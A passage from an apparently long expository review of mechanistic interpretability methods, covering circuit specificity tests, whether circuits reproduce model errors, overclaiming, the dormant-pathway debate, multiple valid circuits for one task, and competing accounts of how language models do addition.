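The content control showed that the values matter here. Matching values lowered the margin by 152 to 189% (anything over 100% reverses the model's preference), but values from an unrelated question also lowered it, by 85 to 92%. Much of the effect is therefore general disruption. The neurons are involved in answering this particular question, but saying that they simply hold "Simba" would be too strong.

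### Trying the circuit on other tasks

If a circuit explains how a model adds numbers, removing it should hurt addition more than removing the circuit for an unrelated task. Li and Subramani call the difference the specificity gap. To calculate it, they measure how much accuracy a task loses when they zero its own circuit, then subtract the average drop in its accuracy when they zero the circuits of the other five tasks.

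Each circuit consisted of the units that ranked in the top 10% by estimated importance on at least half of the examples. The researchers built circuits from whole components (attention heads and MLP blocks) and from individual neurons, and estimated importance with both integrated gradients and a related method, relevance patching. They also measured consistency, the share of a typical example's top units that belong to the task's circuit.

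| Units | Method | Consistency | Specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Components | Integrated gradients | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Components | Relevance patching | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
| Neurons | Integrated gradients | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| Neurons | Relevance patching | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

When the circuits were made of components, zeroing another task's circuit did almost as much damage as zeroing the task's own. These circuits were largely the same; in Llama-3.2-3B, all six shared 17 components, 14 of them MLP blocks. The neuron circuits were much more specific, but few neurons recurred from one example to the next, so these circuits describe individual examples better than the task. Li and Subramani repeated their tests with average values instead of zeros and reached the same conclusions.

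A circuit that fails this test may still contain the mechanism, because tasks that share steps can share components. A head that copies names, for example, would be useful in many tasks. Li and Subramani accept this and suggest that such reuse might help models generalize. But the shared components may also be ones the model needs for almost everything, in which case listing them does little to explain how it does any one task.

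To look for components specific to one task, the researchers compared circuits in pairs and zeroed only the components that were in one task's circuit but not the other's. Zeroing the components exclusive to addition removed 95% of the model's accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks. For the remaining five tasks, zeroing the exclusive components hurt performance on other tasks about as much as on the task itself, or more. These experiments could therefore support a claim that some components are special to addition, but they don't support similar claims about the other tasks.

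### Checking whether the circuit makes the same mistakes

An explanation of a model's behavior should also cover its wrong answers. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) tested this on the Mary-and-John task, where GPT-2 small chose the wrong name in 884 of 100,000 sentences. A circuit that reproduced none of these errors could still agree with the model more than 99% of the time. Zhang and colleagues therefore measured agreement separately for the model's right and wrong answers.

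The 26-head circuit that Wang and colleagues published made the same choice as the model on 99.5% of the sentences the model got right, but on only 15.2% of those it got wrong. There are only two names to choose from, so the circuit gave the correct answer on the other 84.8%. Three circuits found by automated methods reproduced between 11.4% and 41.7% of the errors. These results come from replacing everything outside the circuit with averages. When everything outside it was replaced with values from other sentences instead, Wang and colleagues' circuit reproduced 40.6% of the errors but matched only 91.2% of the right answers.

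Circuits may reproduce a model's errors less well than its right answers because models tend to make mistakes when the choice is close, and a small inaccuracy in a circuit can then change the outcome. To check this, Zhang and colleagues compared errors with right answers that the model had chosen by equally small margins. On the Mary-and-John task, the circuits were still worse at reproducing errors. On a set of hard science questions, the difference disappeared for one circuit in Llama-3.1-8B, which matched 46.7% of the close right answers and 54.9% of the errors. That circuit is unreliable whenever the choice is close, which is a different fault from leaving out the causes of errors.

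To find what the Mary-and-John circuit was missing, they then searched 3,574 possible additions, each an attention head at a particular kind of position in the sentence, and selected 63. They tested the larger circuit on 26,000 new sentences, 225 of which the model got wrong.

| Circuit | Errors reproduced | Right answers reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 14.2% | 99.3% |
| With the 63 additions | 75.1% | 98.9% |

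Random additions with the same structure reproduced only 17 to 41% of the errors, and biasing the original circuit toward the repeated name reproduced 20%.

The larger circuit reproduced 137 errors that the original had missed, and many of them depended on the object in the sentence. When Zhang and colleagues changed what the added heads read at that position, for example from "bone" to "snack", the circuit switched to the correct name in 107 of the 137 cases. In 68 of these 107, the correction disappeared when they held the output of the S-inhibition heads fixed. The object can therefore affect which name those heads suppress. Wang and colleagues' three-step algorithm uses only the names, so it does not fully explain the model's choices.

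### Keeping claims within the evidence

Sometimes an explanation fails only because it is worded too strongly. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sorts evidence and claims into three levels taken from the computer scientist Judea Pearl.

- **Association:** two things occur together. A successful probe is evidence of this kind.
- **Intervention:** changing one thing changes another. Ablation and activation patching provide this evidence.
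- **Counterfactual:** on a particular input, the output would have been different if some component had been different. Joshi and colleagues also put claims that a mechanism is necessary or unique at this level.

They applied the scheme to 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers. Of the 185 claims they could score, 53.5% used language that could imply a higher level than the method supported. In 12.4% of cases, the difference was two levels. Often a paper showed by patching that a set of components affects a behavior, then called that set "the circuit", which suggests there is no other. Patching cannot establish that the set is the only one. In some of Yavuz's questions, two non-overlapping sets of neurons could each change the answer.

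The exact percentage is less reliable than the general pattern. A language model did most of the annotation, and humans checked some of it. When seven models independently classified the same claims, they agreed only moderately on how strong each claim was. The original annotator was one of the seven, and this time, with a fixed prompt, it flagged only 41.9% of the claims. Joshi and colleagues recalculated their figure without the cases that depended only on the word "the" or on conventional verbs, and got 47%.

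They also treat the verb "encodes" inconsistently. Their annotation instructions put "the model encodes X" at the counterfactual level, but their checklist for other researchers puts it at the level of association. They warn that the survey measures wording and should not be cited as evidence that the underlying findings are wrong.

A claim that goes beyond the evidence is often easy to reword. Yavuz's first experiment supports "setting these neurons to zero lowers the margin by 27%," but not "these neurons encode the capital city."

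### The dispute over dormant pathways

An intervention can also mislead by creating the effect the researcher is looking for. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) raised this problem for patching along a single direction in activation space.

They illustrate it with a tiny network whose output equals its input. For input *x*, its three hidden neurons have the values *x*, 0 and *x*. The output is twice neuron 2 plus neuron 3. Neuron 3 alone determines the output, because neuron 1 has no connection to the output and neuron 2 is always 0.

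If we run the network on the input 1 and patch in the value from the input 5 along a direction that mixes neurons 1 and 2 equally, the hidden values change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The network behaves as if its input had been 5, so the patched direction seems to carry the input. But neuron 1 supplied the difference between the inputs, and neuron 2 passed it to the output. No ordinary input makes the network use this route, which Makelov and colleagues call a dormant pathway.

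Using an automated search, Makelov and colleagues found a direction in the layer 8 MLP of GPT-2 small that seemed to hold the order of the two names in the Mary-and-John task. Patching along this direction lowered the margin between the names by 46.7%, although patching the whole MLP did not lower it at all. When they removed the part of the direction that has no connection to the MLP's output, the effect fell to 13.5%. A direction in the residual stream after layer 8 passed the same check, as its effect fell only from 140.7% to 127.5%. They concluded that the residual-stream direction was genuine and the MLP direction was an "interpretability illusion".

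Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had helped develop the search method, disagreed. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, they argued that the check also rejects good explanations. In the tiny network, they applied it to neuron 3, which does carry the input. Without the disconnected part of the neuron's direction, the patched output was 1.8 instead of 5.

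That figure depends on whether the direction is rescaled. Removing part of a direction shortens it, and Wu and colleagues did not rescale what remained. If we rescale it to length one, as the usual definition of patching requires, the output is 5 and neuron 3 passes. But the misleading mixture of neurons 1 and 2 then passes too, because in a network with a single output, only one direction affects that output. The tiny network is therefore too simple to show whether the check works.

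Wu and colleagues' objection to the GPT-2 result is stronger. Patching the MLP direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they interpreted as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had defended using the margin by arguing that several components often contribute to the same task, so one can matter without changing the answer by itself. Wu and colleagues also criticized a separate experiment on factual knowledge, in which Makelov and colleagues had fitted each direction to a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair.

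The two teams disagreed about the word "illusion" but agreed on where GPT-2 stores the order of the names. Wu and colleagues repeated the search and found an interchange intervention accuracy of 70% in the residual stream after layer 8 and 4% in the MLP. Neither team would accept the MLP direction as the explanation. They did not settle whether failing the check is enough to reject a direction, because Wu and colleagues expect genuine representations to have disconnected parts too. A failed check is best treated as a reason to test the direction on new examples and compare its effect with that of patching the whole component.

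### Reject, narrow or repair

A researcher should reject an explanation when it predicts a result that the test could have detected but that did not occur. The claim that Yavuz's 12 neurons carry the answer to the capital-city questions fails this way. Doing worse than a random network leaves an explanation without support but does not contradict it.

When a weaker claim fits all the results, as it often does, it is better to narrow the explanation than to discard it. For example, Li and Subramani's component circuits mostly support the claim that the model needs certain parts for a task, but not the claim that those parts distinguish the task from others. The narrower claim may no longer conflict with the rival explanation.

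Repairing an explanation makes sense when it is right about most of the mechanism and a specific addition fixes the failure. The addition should work on new data, do better than random additions of the same size, and do little harm elsewhere. The larger Mary-and-John circuit meets these conditions, but it adds about 62 attention-head outputs per sentence to a circuit of 26 heads. Adding more of the model can improve a circuit's score, and a circuit containing the whole model would reproduce all of the model's errors. The best reason to accept the repair is therefore the discovery that the object influences the S-inhibition heads, since this explains what some of the added parts do.

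Researchers should be especially careful about rejecting an explanation because an ablation had little effect. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a simple example. A network copies its input, 0 or 1, to two internal nodes, A and B, and outputs 1 if either node is 1. Setting either node to zero on its own never changes the output, because the other still carries the signal. A researcher who tested the nodes one at a time might conclude that neither matters. Setting both to zero shows that the network needs at least one of them. Setting A to 1 when the input is 0 also changes the output, which shows that A can control it.

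Language models can be harder to test because some components, such as GPT-2's backup name movers, take over only after an ablation. Other researchers have called such compensation by later layers the Hydra effect. Someone who looked only at the 5% drop in the margin after removing the three name movers might reject the true claim that they normally copy the name. Similar compensation could explain the small effect of removing the Boolean logic circuits.

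To guard against this, a researcher can ablate the suspected backups together with the main components. They can also hold all later components at their values from the normal run, so that those components can't compensate. If the name movers normally do the copying, the margin should then fall sharply, so a margin that barely changes is evidence against that explanation.

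## What to do when several explanations pass every test

Sometimes two conflicting explanations both pass every test, and both match the network as closely as anyone can measure. Either the network contains both mechanisms, or the tests are too weak to show which one it uses. A researcher should respond differently in the two cases.

### Every explanation of a small network

To see how many explanations can pass every test, Méloux and colleagues trained a network small enough to search exhaustively. It computes XOR and has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, one output and 18 connections.

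They first ran every possible circuit by itself, with the rest of the network removed, and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then went through each of these circuits layer by layer and listed the logic gates, such as AND or OR, that fit each neuron's activations. The average circuit had 535.8 complete interpretations, for a total of about 45,500 explanations. The true number is higher, because they considered only interpretations that place each gate in a single neuron.

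The researchers also started from two algorithms for XOR and tried to place each one's intermediate steps in every possible group of neurons. Both algorithms fit the network, with 159 placements between them reaching an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%. These placements are stronger evidence than the interpreted circuits because they matched the network when the researchers swapped activations, while the circuits only had to be consistent with the activations on the test data.

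Méloux and colleagues found that larger networks had more explanations. They trained networks on logic gates and widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five. The median number of interpreted circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect placements rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect placement, and none had exactly one interpreted circuit.

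Training a network on more gates at once reduced the number of explanations per gate, perhaps because the network had fewer neurons to spare. The number fell as the gates increased from one to four, then leveled off. Language models learn many tasks, so they might have fewer explanations per task than their size suggests.

Nobody can list every circuit in a large network, but the problem of having several valid circuits does not seem to go away as networks grow. Méloux and colleagues trained a bigger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits after searching only its last few layers. Any valid circuit in the earlier layers could continue into any of these, so if the whole network has one valid circuit, it has at least 3,209.

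### Different circuits for one task in GPT-2

In a language model, researchers can find one circuit and then search for another as different from it as possible. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) did this for the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 small. It used an existing method that gives each of the model's roughly 32,500 edges a score between 0 and 1, then adjusts the scores until only a small subgraph remains. The method looks for a subgraph that does the task when every other edge is set to zero. It also favors subgraphs that have few edges and whose removal makes the model fail.

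For the second search, Chen and colleagues added a penalty for reusing edges from the first subgraph, *R*:

overlap penalty = (1/*N*) Σ *p*ₑ, summed over the edges *e* in *R*,

where *N* is the total number of edges. Keeping an edge from *R* now has a cost, so the search does it only when the edge is hard to replace.

The result was two subgraphs, A with 1,158 edges and B with 1,289. Each ranked the correct name above the incorrect one in 100% of the test sentences. They shared 96 edges, or 4.1% of the edges that appear in either. Two random subgraphs of these sizes would share about 46. On grammar and computer code tasks, pairs of accurate subgraphs overlapped by 5 to 11%.

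The 4.1% makes the subgraphs look more different than they are. A and B mostly connect the same components in different ways. Of the components that appear in either subgraph, 64% appear in both. Chen and colleagues also repeated the search until they had 20 subgraphs. All 20 shared the same 11 edges, and with those 11 alone, the model gave the correct name more than 90% of the time, so the hundreds of edges that vary between subgraphs add little accuracy.

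Among the 11, Chen and colleagues found three edges that reach 86.7% by themselves. These edges run from the input to the first MLP layer, from there to attention head 10.7, and from that head to the output. Removing the three edges from the subgraphs already found cut average accuracy to 52.3% (guessing would give 50%), and a new search without them found no subgraph with an accuracy above 80% on the full set of sentences. Chen and colleagues still argue that the three edges are not essential. The same restricted search succeeded when all the sentences gave the names in the same order.

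If the second name in every sentence is the one that repeats, as in "Mary and John went to the store, John gave", the answer is always the first name. A subgraph could then score well by choosing the first name without detecting any repetition. Its success would not show that the model can do the full task without the three edges.

Chen and colleagues explain the variety of subgraphs with a counting argument. Suppose each edge adds a fixed amount to the model's preference for "Mary". If four edges add 1, 4, 2 and 3, the first two together have the same effect as the last two. A large model has so many subsets of edges that some are bound to have nearly equal totals. Small differences between totals do not change the answer if the model prefers the right name by a wide enough margin.

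This argument treats the effects of edges as additive, which is only approximately true of a transformer. It also gets weaker as the number of test sentences grows, because two subsets of edges have to match on every sentence. In the proof's simplified graph, GPT-2 small has 156 edges, and counting alone cannot guarantee a match on 156 or more sentences. A guaranteed match shows only that two subgraphs agree with each other, and Chen and colleagues have to assume separately that both agree with the full model.

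### Whether the intact model works this way

A more basic objection is that a search that can switch 32,500 edges on or off could find a combination that gives the right answers when everything else is set to zero, even though the intact model never computes them that way.

The three-edge subgraph looks like an example. It has no edge that controls where head 10.7 attends, so the head attends equally to every token so far. Wang and colleagues had found that this head lowers the scores of the names it attends to. In the subgraph, it probably lowers "John" more than "Mary" because "John" occurs twice, and this seems to be how the subgraph gets the right name. In the intact model, the head attends mostly to "Mary" and so lowers the score of the correct answer.

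The larger subgraphs raise a similar doubt. Chen and colleagues say that the mechanisms are all active when the model runs normally. If B were active and sufficient, the model should still do the task after losing A, because 1,193 of B's edges would remain. But without A, the model chose the correct name only 46.2% of the time.

B may have failed because it lost the 96 edges it shares with A, in which case the two are not independent. Or B may work only when the rest of the model is inactive. To find out, researchers could remove only the 1,062 edges that are in A but not in B. If the model still did the task, it would at least not depend on those edges. They could also run the same search on copies of GPT-2 with random weights, following the method in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*. Finding accurate subgraphs in those copies would show that the search can construct a solution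 from a network that never learned one.

Removing any one of the three edges from the full model left its accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but removing any two cut it to about 31%, so the model depends on these edges somehow. An accuracy of 31% is well below the guessing rate, though, so removing two edges pushed the model toward the wrong name. That could be a side effect of setting edges to zero.

Chen and colleagues show that a subgraph's success in isolation is poor evidence that it is the model's only mechanism, but they do not show that GPT-2 uses many different mechanisms for this task.

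### Different neurons, same change of answer

Yavuz's experiments on two-step riddles avoid part of this problem, because they leave the rest of the model running. Copying in the values that 12 neurons had on a simpler question made a model answer "Simba" instead of "Scar". Twelve neurons have only 4,096 subsets, so Yavuz tested them all. On the *Lion King* riddle, the smallest subset that changed the preferred answer had four neurons in Qwen3-1.7B, seven in Gemma-3-1B and eight in Llama-3.2-1B.

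Across the three models, the full group of 12 neurons reversed the model's preference in 28 cases. In 17 of these, two subsets with no neurons in common could each reverse it. This happened mostly when the original answer led by a small margin.

| Original margin | Cases | Cases with two separate subsets |
|---|---|---|
| Below 4 logits | 15 | 13 |
| 4 logits or more | 13 | 4 |

Yavuz chose the 4-logit cutoff after seeing the results for one of the models, and the riddles with small margins may differ from the rest in other ways. The pattern still needs to be confirmed on new riddles.

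The neurons' effects roughly added up, which could explain why separate subsets each reversed the preference. Suppose each of the 12 neurons lowers the margin by 1 logit. If the margin is 3, any four neurons reverse the preference, and the group contains three separate sets of four. If the margin is 6, it takes seven neurons, and any two sets of seven overlap. Separate subsets can therefore be parts of a single contribution spread over many neurons, and each part looks sufficient when the margin is small. The control on capital-city questions also showed that a change of answer doesn't reveal what the neurons carry.

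### Redundancy and underdetermination

When two explanations pass every test, the network may be redundant, running two mechanisms that can each produce the behavior on their own. Both explanations are then true, as long as neither is presented as the only one. The other possibility is underdetermination, where the evidence fits both explanations but at most one is true.

The network whose nodes A and B both copy its input illustrates the difference. Its output is 1 if either node is 1. For comparison, two other networks also copy the input to both nodes, but in each, the output depends on only one node.

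| Experiment | Output depends on A or B | Output depends only on A | Output depends only on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input 0, no intervention | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Input 1, no intervention | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Input 0, set A to 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Input 0, set B to 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Watching the network run is not enough to tell which of the three possibilities is true. The last two experiments resolve this underdetermination. If setting each node to 1 on its own changes the output, the pathways are redundant. If only one node changes the output, the explanation that relies on the other node is false.

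The usual test of a circuit is less informative. In the redundant network, a circuit containing only A passes when we set B to zero, and vice versa, so each circuit looks like a complete explanation.

The equivalent experiment in a real network is to change the intermediate value that one explanation posits while holding the other explanation's value fixed, then repeat this with the roles reversed. It helps to try both changes meant to turn the output on and changes meant to turn it off, since changing one of two redundant pathways may do only the first.

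Sometimes this experiment is impossible because both explanations place their steps in the same neurons, so changing one value also changes the other. This must be common in the XOR network. Its six hidden neurons cannot hold tens of thousands of separate mechanisms, so most of its surviving explanations are different accounts of the same few operations. GPT-2's subgraphs are harder to classify until someone removes the edges unique to each. For Yavuz's neurons, a single spread-out contribution seems at least as likely as two separate mechanisms.

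### Stricter tests

The most direct response to underdetermination is to add tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that if at least one explanation is exactly right, adding tests can only shrink the set that passes them all. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring an explanation to account for all the network's internal states and to give a causal reason for every component it leaves out.

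Chen and colleagues provide some evidence that demanding tests help. Using another search method, they found that pairs of circuits that only had to choose the right name overlapped by as little as 6.4%. When the circuits had to match GPT-2's probabilities for every possible next word, the lowest overlap rose to 34%, so part of the original variety came from the less demanding goal. Their main experiments also used sentences that GPT-2 gets right, so comparing the subgraphs on its mistakes might separate them further.

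But stricter tests may still leave several explanations. The 159 placements in the XOR network had already passed a demanding causal test. In a large model, nobody knows in advance which interventions will separate two candidates, because a redundant pathway may operate only in certain contexts. More testing makes sense while researchers can name an experiment where the explanations predict different results. If they cannot, repeating the old tests on more data will not help.

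### Choosing the better explanation

Scientists often prefer the simpler of two theories that fit the data equally well. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) want interpretability researchers to do this systematically. They call simplicity and similar qualities explanatory virtues, and argue that an explanation with more of them is more likely to be true. Three of these virtues could serve as tie-breakers.

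- **Simplicity** has several measures. Parsimony counts the entities in an explanation, conciseness is the length of its description in bits, and a third measure is the length of the shortest program that generates it.
- **Precision** is how narrowly an explanation limits what we should expect to see. Formally, it is the average log-probability that the explanation gives to the data, if the explanation is true.
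- **Unification** is the part of precision that comes from connecting observations. It compares the probability of all the observations together with the product of their separate probabilities.

For example, suppose an explanation implies that a model will get two questions both right or both wrong, with equal probability. Each answer alone has a probability of 1/2, so multiplying the two probabilities gives 1/4 for any pair of answers. Under the explanation, each of the two possible outcomes has a probability of 1/2, twice that product, so the explanation's unification score is log₂ 2, or 1 bit.

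Different measures of simplicity can rank the same explanations differently. An explanation with three heads that each follow a complicated rule is more parsimonious than one with five heads that all follow the same short rule, but it may take longer to write down. Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider it an open question which measure is right for interpretability.

Simplicity may not decide between the explanations, even with an agreed way to measure it. Méloux and colleagues found that it could not single out one explanation in their networks, and they doubt that one extra node is a good reason to dismiss an entirely different account. In the redundant two-node network, the circuit with only A and the circuit with only B are equally simple. Both are simpler than the correct explanation, which includes both nodes, so a preference for small circuits would reject the correct explanation.

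Precision and unification are more useful because they lead to further tests. A precise explanation rules out more, so an experiment is more likely to show that it is wrong if it is. A unifying explanation also applies to other tasks, where researchers can check it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi rate circuit explanations poorly on unification, since most describe one task and do not relate its parts to circuits for other tasks. If one of two rival explanations predicts that a head copies names in every kind of sentence, and experiments confirm this, the result is new evidence for that explanation. Until researchers run those experiments, the virtues are a good guide to which explanation to test first, though they give only weak reason to believe it.

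### Usefulness without truth

Another response is to stop asking which explanation is true. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen defended this kind of view, constructive empiricism, in *The Scientific Image* (1980). He held that science aims at theories that are empirically adequate, meaning that everything they imply about observable things is correct. So a scientist can accept and use the theory of electrons without deciding whether electrons exist.

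Méloux and colleagues discuss a pragmatic reply to their own results. If an explanation lets people predict and control a model, it may not need to be unique. For example, someone who wants to predict which name GPT-2 will choose can use either of two circuits that always agree.

This works only while the circuits agree. Empirical adequacy covers everything observable, including cases nobody has checked, and two explanations that match on the sentences tested so far may differ on others. Joshi and colleagues raise this objection to purely pragmatic interpretability, citing probes that fail when the inputs change and edits to a model's factual knowledge that stop working when someone rephrases the question. They argue that passing a test is informative only if explanations that would fail in use also fail the test.

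Constructive empiricism is also a stricter standard for interpretability research than it may seem. Van Fraassen limited the observable to what people can perceive unaided. If we extend it to what researchers can record, every activation in a network is observable. An explanation that gets the outputs right but the intermediate activations wrong is then inadequate, even if we don't require explanations to be true.

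When several explanations pass every test, how much the choice between them matters depends on what they will be used for. According to Joshi and colleagues, a classifier that only has to separate two kinds of input can work despite a lot of ambiguity about how the model represents them. Steering a model requires finding the right group of directions for a concept, and editing its knowledge requires finding the individual elements.

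### Reporting every explanation that survives

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends that researchers report every explanation that fits when the evidence cannot single one out. For the redundant two-node network, someone who had run only the usual circuit test would report that A alone, B alone, and both together all fit the results. Reporting the full set is more honest than publishing whichever circuit the search happened to find, and it shows other researchers which experiment to run next.

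Researchers could also give each candidate explanation a starting probability and update it as results come in. Explanations that always predict the same results would keep their relative probabilities however much data arrived, so the ambiguity would remain visible. The starting probabilities would determine which of these explanations looks best, and researchers would have to report them too.

Listing every surviving explanation is practical only when there are few. No one could read a report with 910,000 explanations, and in a language model researchers can't find them all. Chen and colleagues' 20 subgraphs are a sample, and the penalty favored subgraphs that differ from one another, so they do not show what a typical subgraph looks like. A workable report would describe how the researchers searched, what the surviving explanations have in common, and where their predictions differ.

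A researcher should withhold judgment when the remaining explanations differ in a way that affects their intended use and no feasible experiment can separate them. Suppose two explanations of how a model refuses harmful requests pass every test, but in one, refusal depends on a single pathway, and in the other, a second pathway can produce it alone. Either explanation is adequate for predicting refusals on familiar requests, but a team that plans to modify the first pathway cannot rely on either, because they lead to different predictions about whether the model would still refuse afterward.

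## Ways of combining explanations, and when pluralism is justified

Explanations often conflict only because researchers present each one as complete. If two explanations are each right about part of a model, researchers may be able to combine them. There are four ways to do this, each with a condition that experiments can check.

### Four ways to combine

In nesting, one explanation describes how a part of the other works. For example, one explanation might say that an attention head copies names, and another might describe how the matrices inside the head do this. The mechanism described by the inner explanation must produce the behavior that the outer one assumes. If someone edits the matrices so that, according to the inner explanation, they should write "Peter" whenever the head attends to "Mary", the model should start answering "Peter".

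Explanations can also cover different inputs. For example, a model may use one mechanism for short sums and another for long ones. The researcher then needs a rule, fixed in advance, for which inputs belong to which mechanism. Without one, anyone could combine two bad explanations into a seemingly good one by assigning each the examples it happens to fit.

In other cases, both mechanisms work on the same input and the output depends on both. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) argues that language models usually work this way. It compares a model to a jury that meets in relays. Each new panel reads the notes on a shared table, which stands for the residual stream, and adds its own. Some jurors reason well and others badly, and the verdict comes from all of them together. Other mechanisms can outweigh a sound one, so a wrong answer does not prove that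 the model lacks a sound mechanism.

The experiment for detecting redundant pathways, changing one while holding the other fixed, also works for parallel contributions. If two mechanisms contribute in parallel, the output should shift as expected from the change to one of them. This test is easy to skip because "many mechanisms contribute" is compatible with almost any result.

Finally, two algorithms may be versions of a single, more abstract one. Unifying them this way is informative only if the abstract algorithm excludes something. "Sort the list, then check it" unifies four of the algorithms that Sun and Toneva built and excludes the two that work by counting. "Compute two intermediate facts, then combine them" unifies the rival XOR algorithms, but it would also fit nearly any other way of computing XOR.

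### Four accounts of addition

Addition in language models is a good test case for these ways of combining explanations, because several teams have studied it and reached conclusions that seem to conflict.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, examined three open models, GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B, on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They propose that the models represent a number *a* by its position on a line and on several dials at once:

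*B*(*a*) = [*a*, cos(2π*a*/*T*), sin(2π*a*/*T*), …], with *T* = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

On the dial with *T* = 10, the hand makes a full turn every ten numbers, so its position gives the last digit. The dial with *T* = 2 separates odd from even. A line combined with a circle makes a helix, and Kantamneni and Tegmark call the whole structure a helix. To add, the model turns each dial by the second number. For 36 + 59, the hand on the *T* = 10 dial starts at 6, and a turn of nine tenths brings it to 5. This is the "Clock" algorithm, which other researchers first described in small networks trained on modular addition.

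The helix was tested by running a model on a sum with a different first number, then replacing the activation at that number with one built from the nine terms of *B*(*a*) for the original number. At the best layer, this raised the logit of the original sum's answer by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for copying in the whole original activation and 6.13 for using a standard nine-dimensional summary of the activations. The helix therefore captures most of what the model uses.

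Kantamneni and Tegmark studied the remaining steps mainly in GPT-J, where MLP layers 14 to 18 build the dials for the sum and later layers turn them into an answer. They could not determine how layers 14 to 18 combine the two numbers. They also acknowledge that the Clock could be one of several methods the models use, partly because the dials for the sum had less effect in Llama than in the other two models.

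Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, had reached a different view. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two Llama 3 models, and examined Llama-3-8B in the most detail. In the second half of that model, about 200 neurons per layer were enough to get most arithmetic right. They plotted each neuron's activity against the two numbers and found recognizable patterns. One neuron responds to subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, while others respond when the first number is even. On "226 − 68 =", many such neurons each add a little to the logit of 158, and together they make it the model's answer.

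Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics", a collection of simple rules with no fixed order. They sorted 91% of the important neurons into types of rule. The labels fit loosely, since a neuron qualified if a little over 60% of its activity overlapped with the rule. When they turned off every neuron of one type, accuracy on the problems that rule covered fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points. Accuracy on other problems fell less.

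In 2025, researchers at Anthropic used circuit tracing to study how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They found two parallel paths. One estimates the size of the answer by adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 to get a number near 92. The other works out that the last digit is 5, because a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together they give 95. When the researchers reversed the features for "ends in 6", the last-digit path collapsed, the size path barely changed, and the model answered 98.

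The feature for "6 plus 9" was also active in text without sums. In one academic citation, the model had to work out a journal's year of publication from its volume number. Replacing the feature with the one for "9 plus 9" changed the model's prediction from 1995 to 1998.

Yan (2025), in *Addition in Four Movements*, studied addition in Llama-3-8B-Instruct layer by layer, mainly with probes. The probes decoded the form of the problem (such as *a* + *b* or *a* + *a*) by layer 14, and decoded the sum and whether each column produced a carry almost perfectly by layer 19. They decoded the sum's individual digits reliably only in later layers, and the correct answer first became the model's top prediction between layers 23 and 31. Yan made no interventions and acknowledges that the evidence is only correlational.

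| Account | Models | Problems | What the researchers changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helix and Clock | GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, Llama-3.1-8B | Sums of numbers from 0 to 99 | Replaced activations with fitted helices |
| Bag of heuristics | GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, Llama-3-8B and 70B | Four operations, numbers up to 1,000 in Llama-3-8B | Turned off neurons by the pattern they respond to |
| Two paths | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Sums of two-digit numbers | Reversed groups of features |
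| Layer by layer | Mainly Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Sums, many of three-digit numbers | Nothing |

### Which claims can stand together

The first two accounts, as published, conflict about GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B. Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that these models use the Clock algorithm, while Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the models use no robust algorithm and that periodic features are only part of the explanation.

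Part of the conflict depends on how we should expect a single neuron to behave. Suppose a neuron receives one signal that depends on the first number and another that depends on the second, and fires when their total is above zero. It cannot fire for every pair that sums to 5 and for no other pair. If it fires for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3, both totals are positive, so the four signals involved add up to more than zero. The totals for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 are made from the same four signals, so at least one of them must be positive, and the neuron also fires for a sum of 4 or 6.

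Anthropic's researchers use this argument to explain why the model needs an intermediate step between reading the numbers and representing their sum. The argument also implies that in GPT-J and Pythia, neurons at this step must have partial, rule-like patterns whichever algorithm they jointly carry out, so finding such neurons is not evidence against the Clock. The argument does not extend directly to Llama, whose neurons multiply two signals together.

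*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence from Llama-3.1-8B that one of the two accounts can fit inside the other. Setting 28 neurons in layer 18 (about 0.2% of that layer's MLP) to zero cut accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%. Each of these neurons responds to a pattern that repeats every 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100, and each writes to the dial with the same period.

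On its own, one of these neurons looks like a heuristic, such as being active when both numbers are even. But the neurons that share a period work as a group. Each contributes an arrow on the dial, longer when the neuron is more active, and the arrows add up to one that points at the sum of the two numbers. The Clock describes what the group computes, and the rule-like patterns describe what each neuron contributes. This is the relation that nesting requires, although Feucht and colleagues did not set out to settle the dispute.

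Their results also begin to fill the gap that Kantamneni and Tegmark left. Turning a dial by a second number requires multiplication, because cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*. Feucht and colleagues found that on calendar and clock questions, such as "What month is six months after August?", about 17 of the 28 neurons received one number through one input and the second through the other, then multiplied them. In plain addition, both inputs mix the two numbers, so it is less clear how the model multiplies there.

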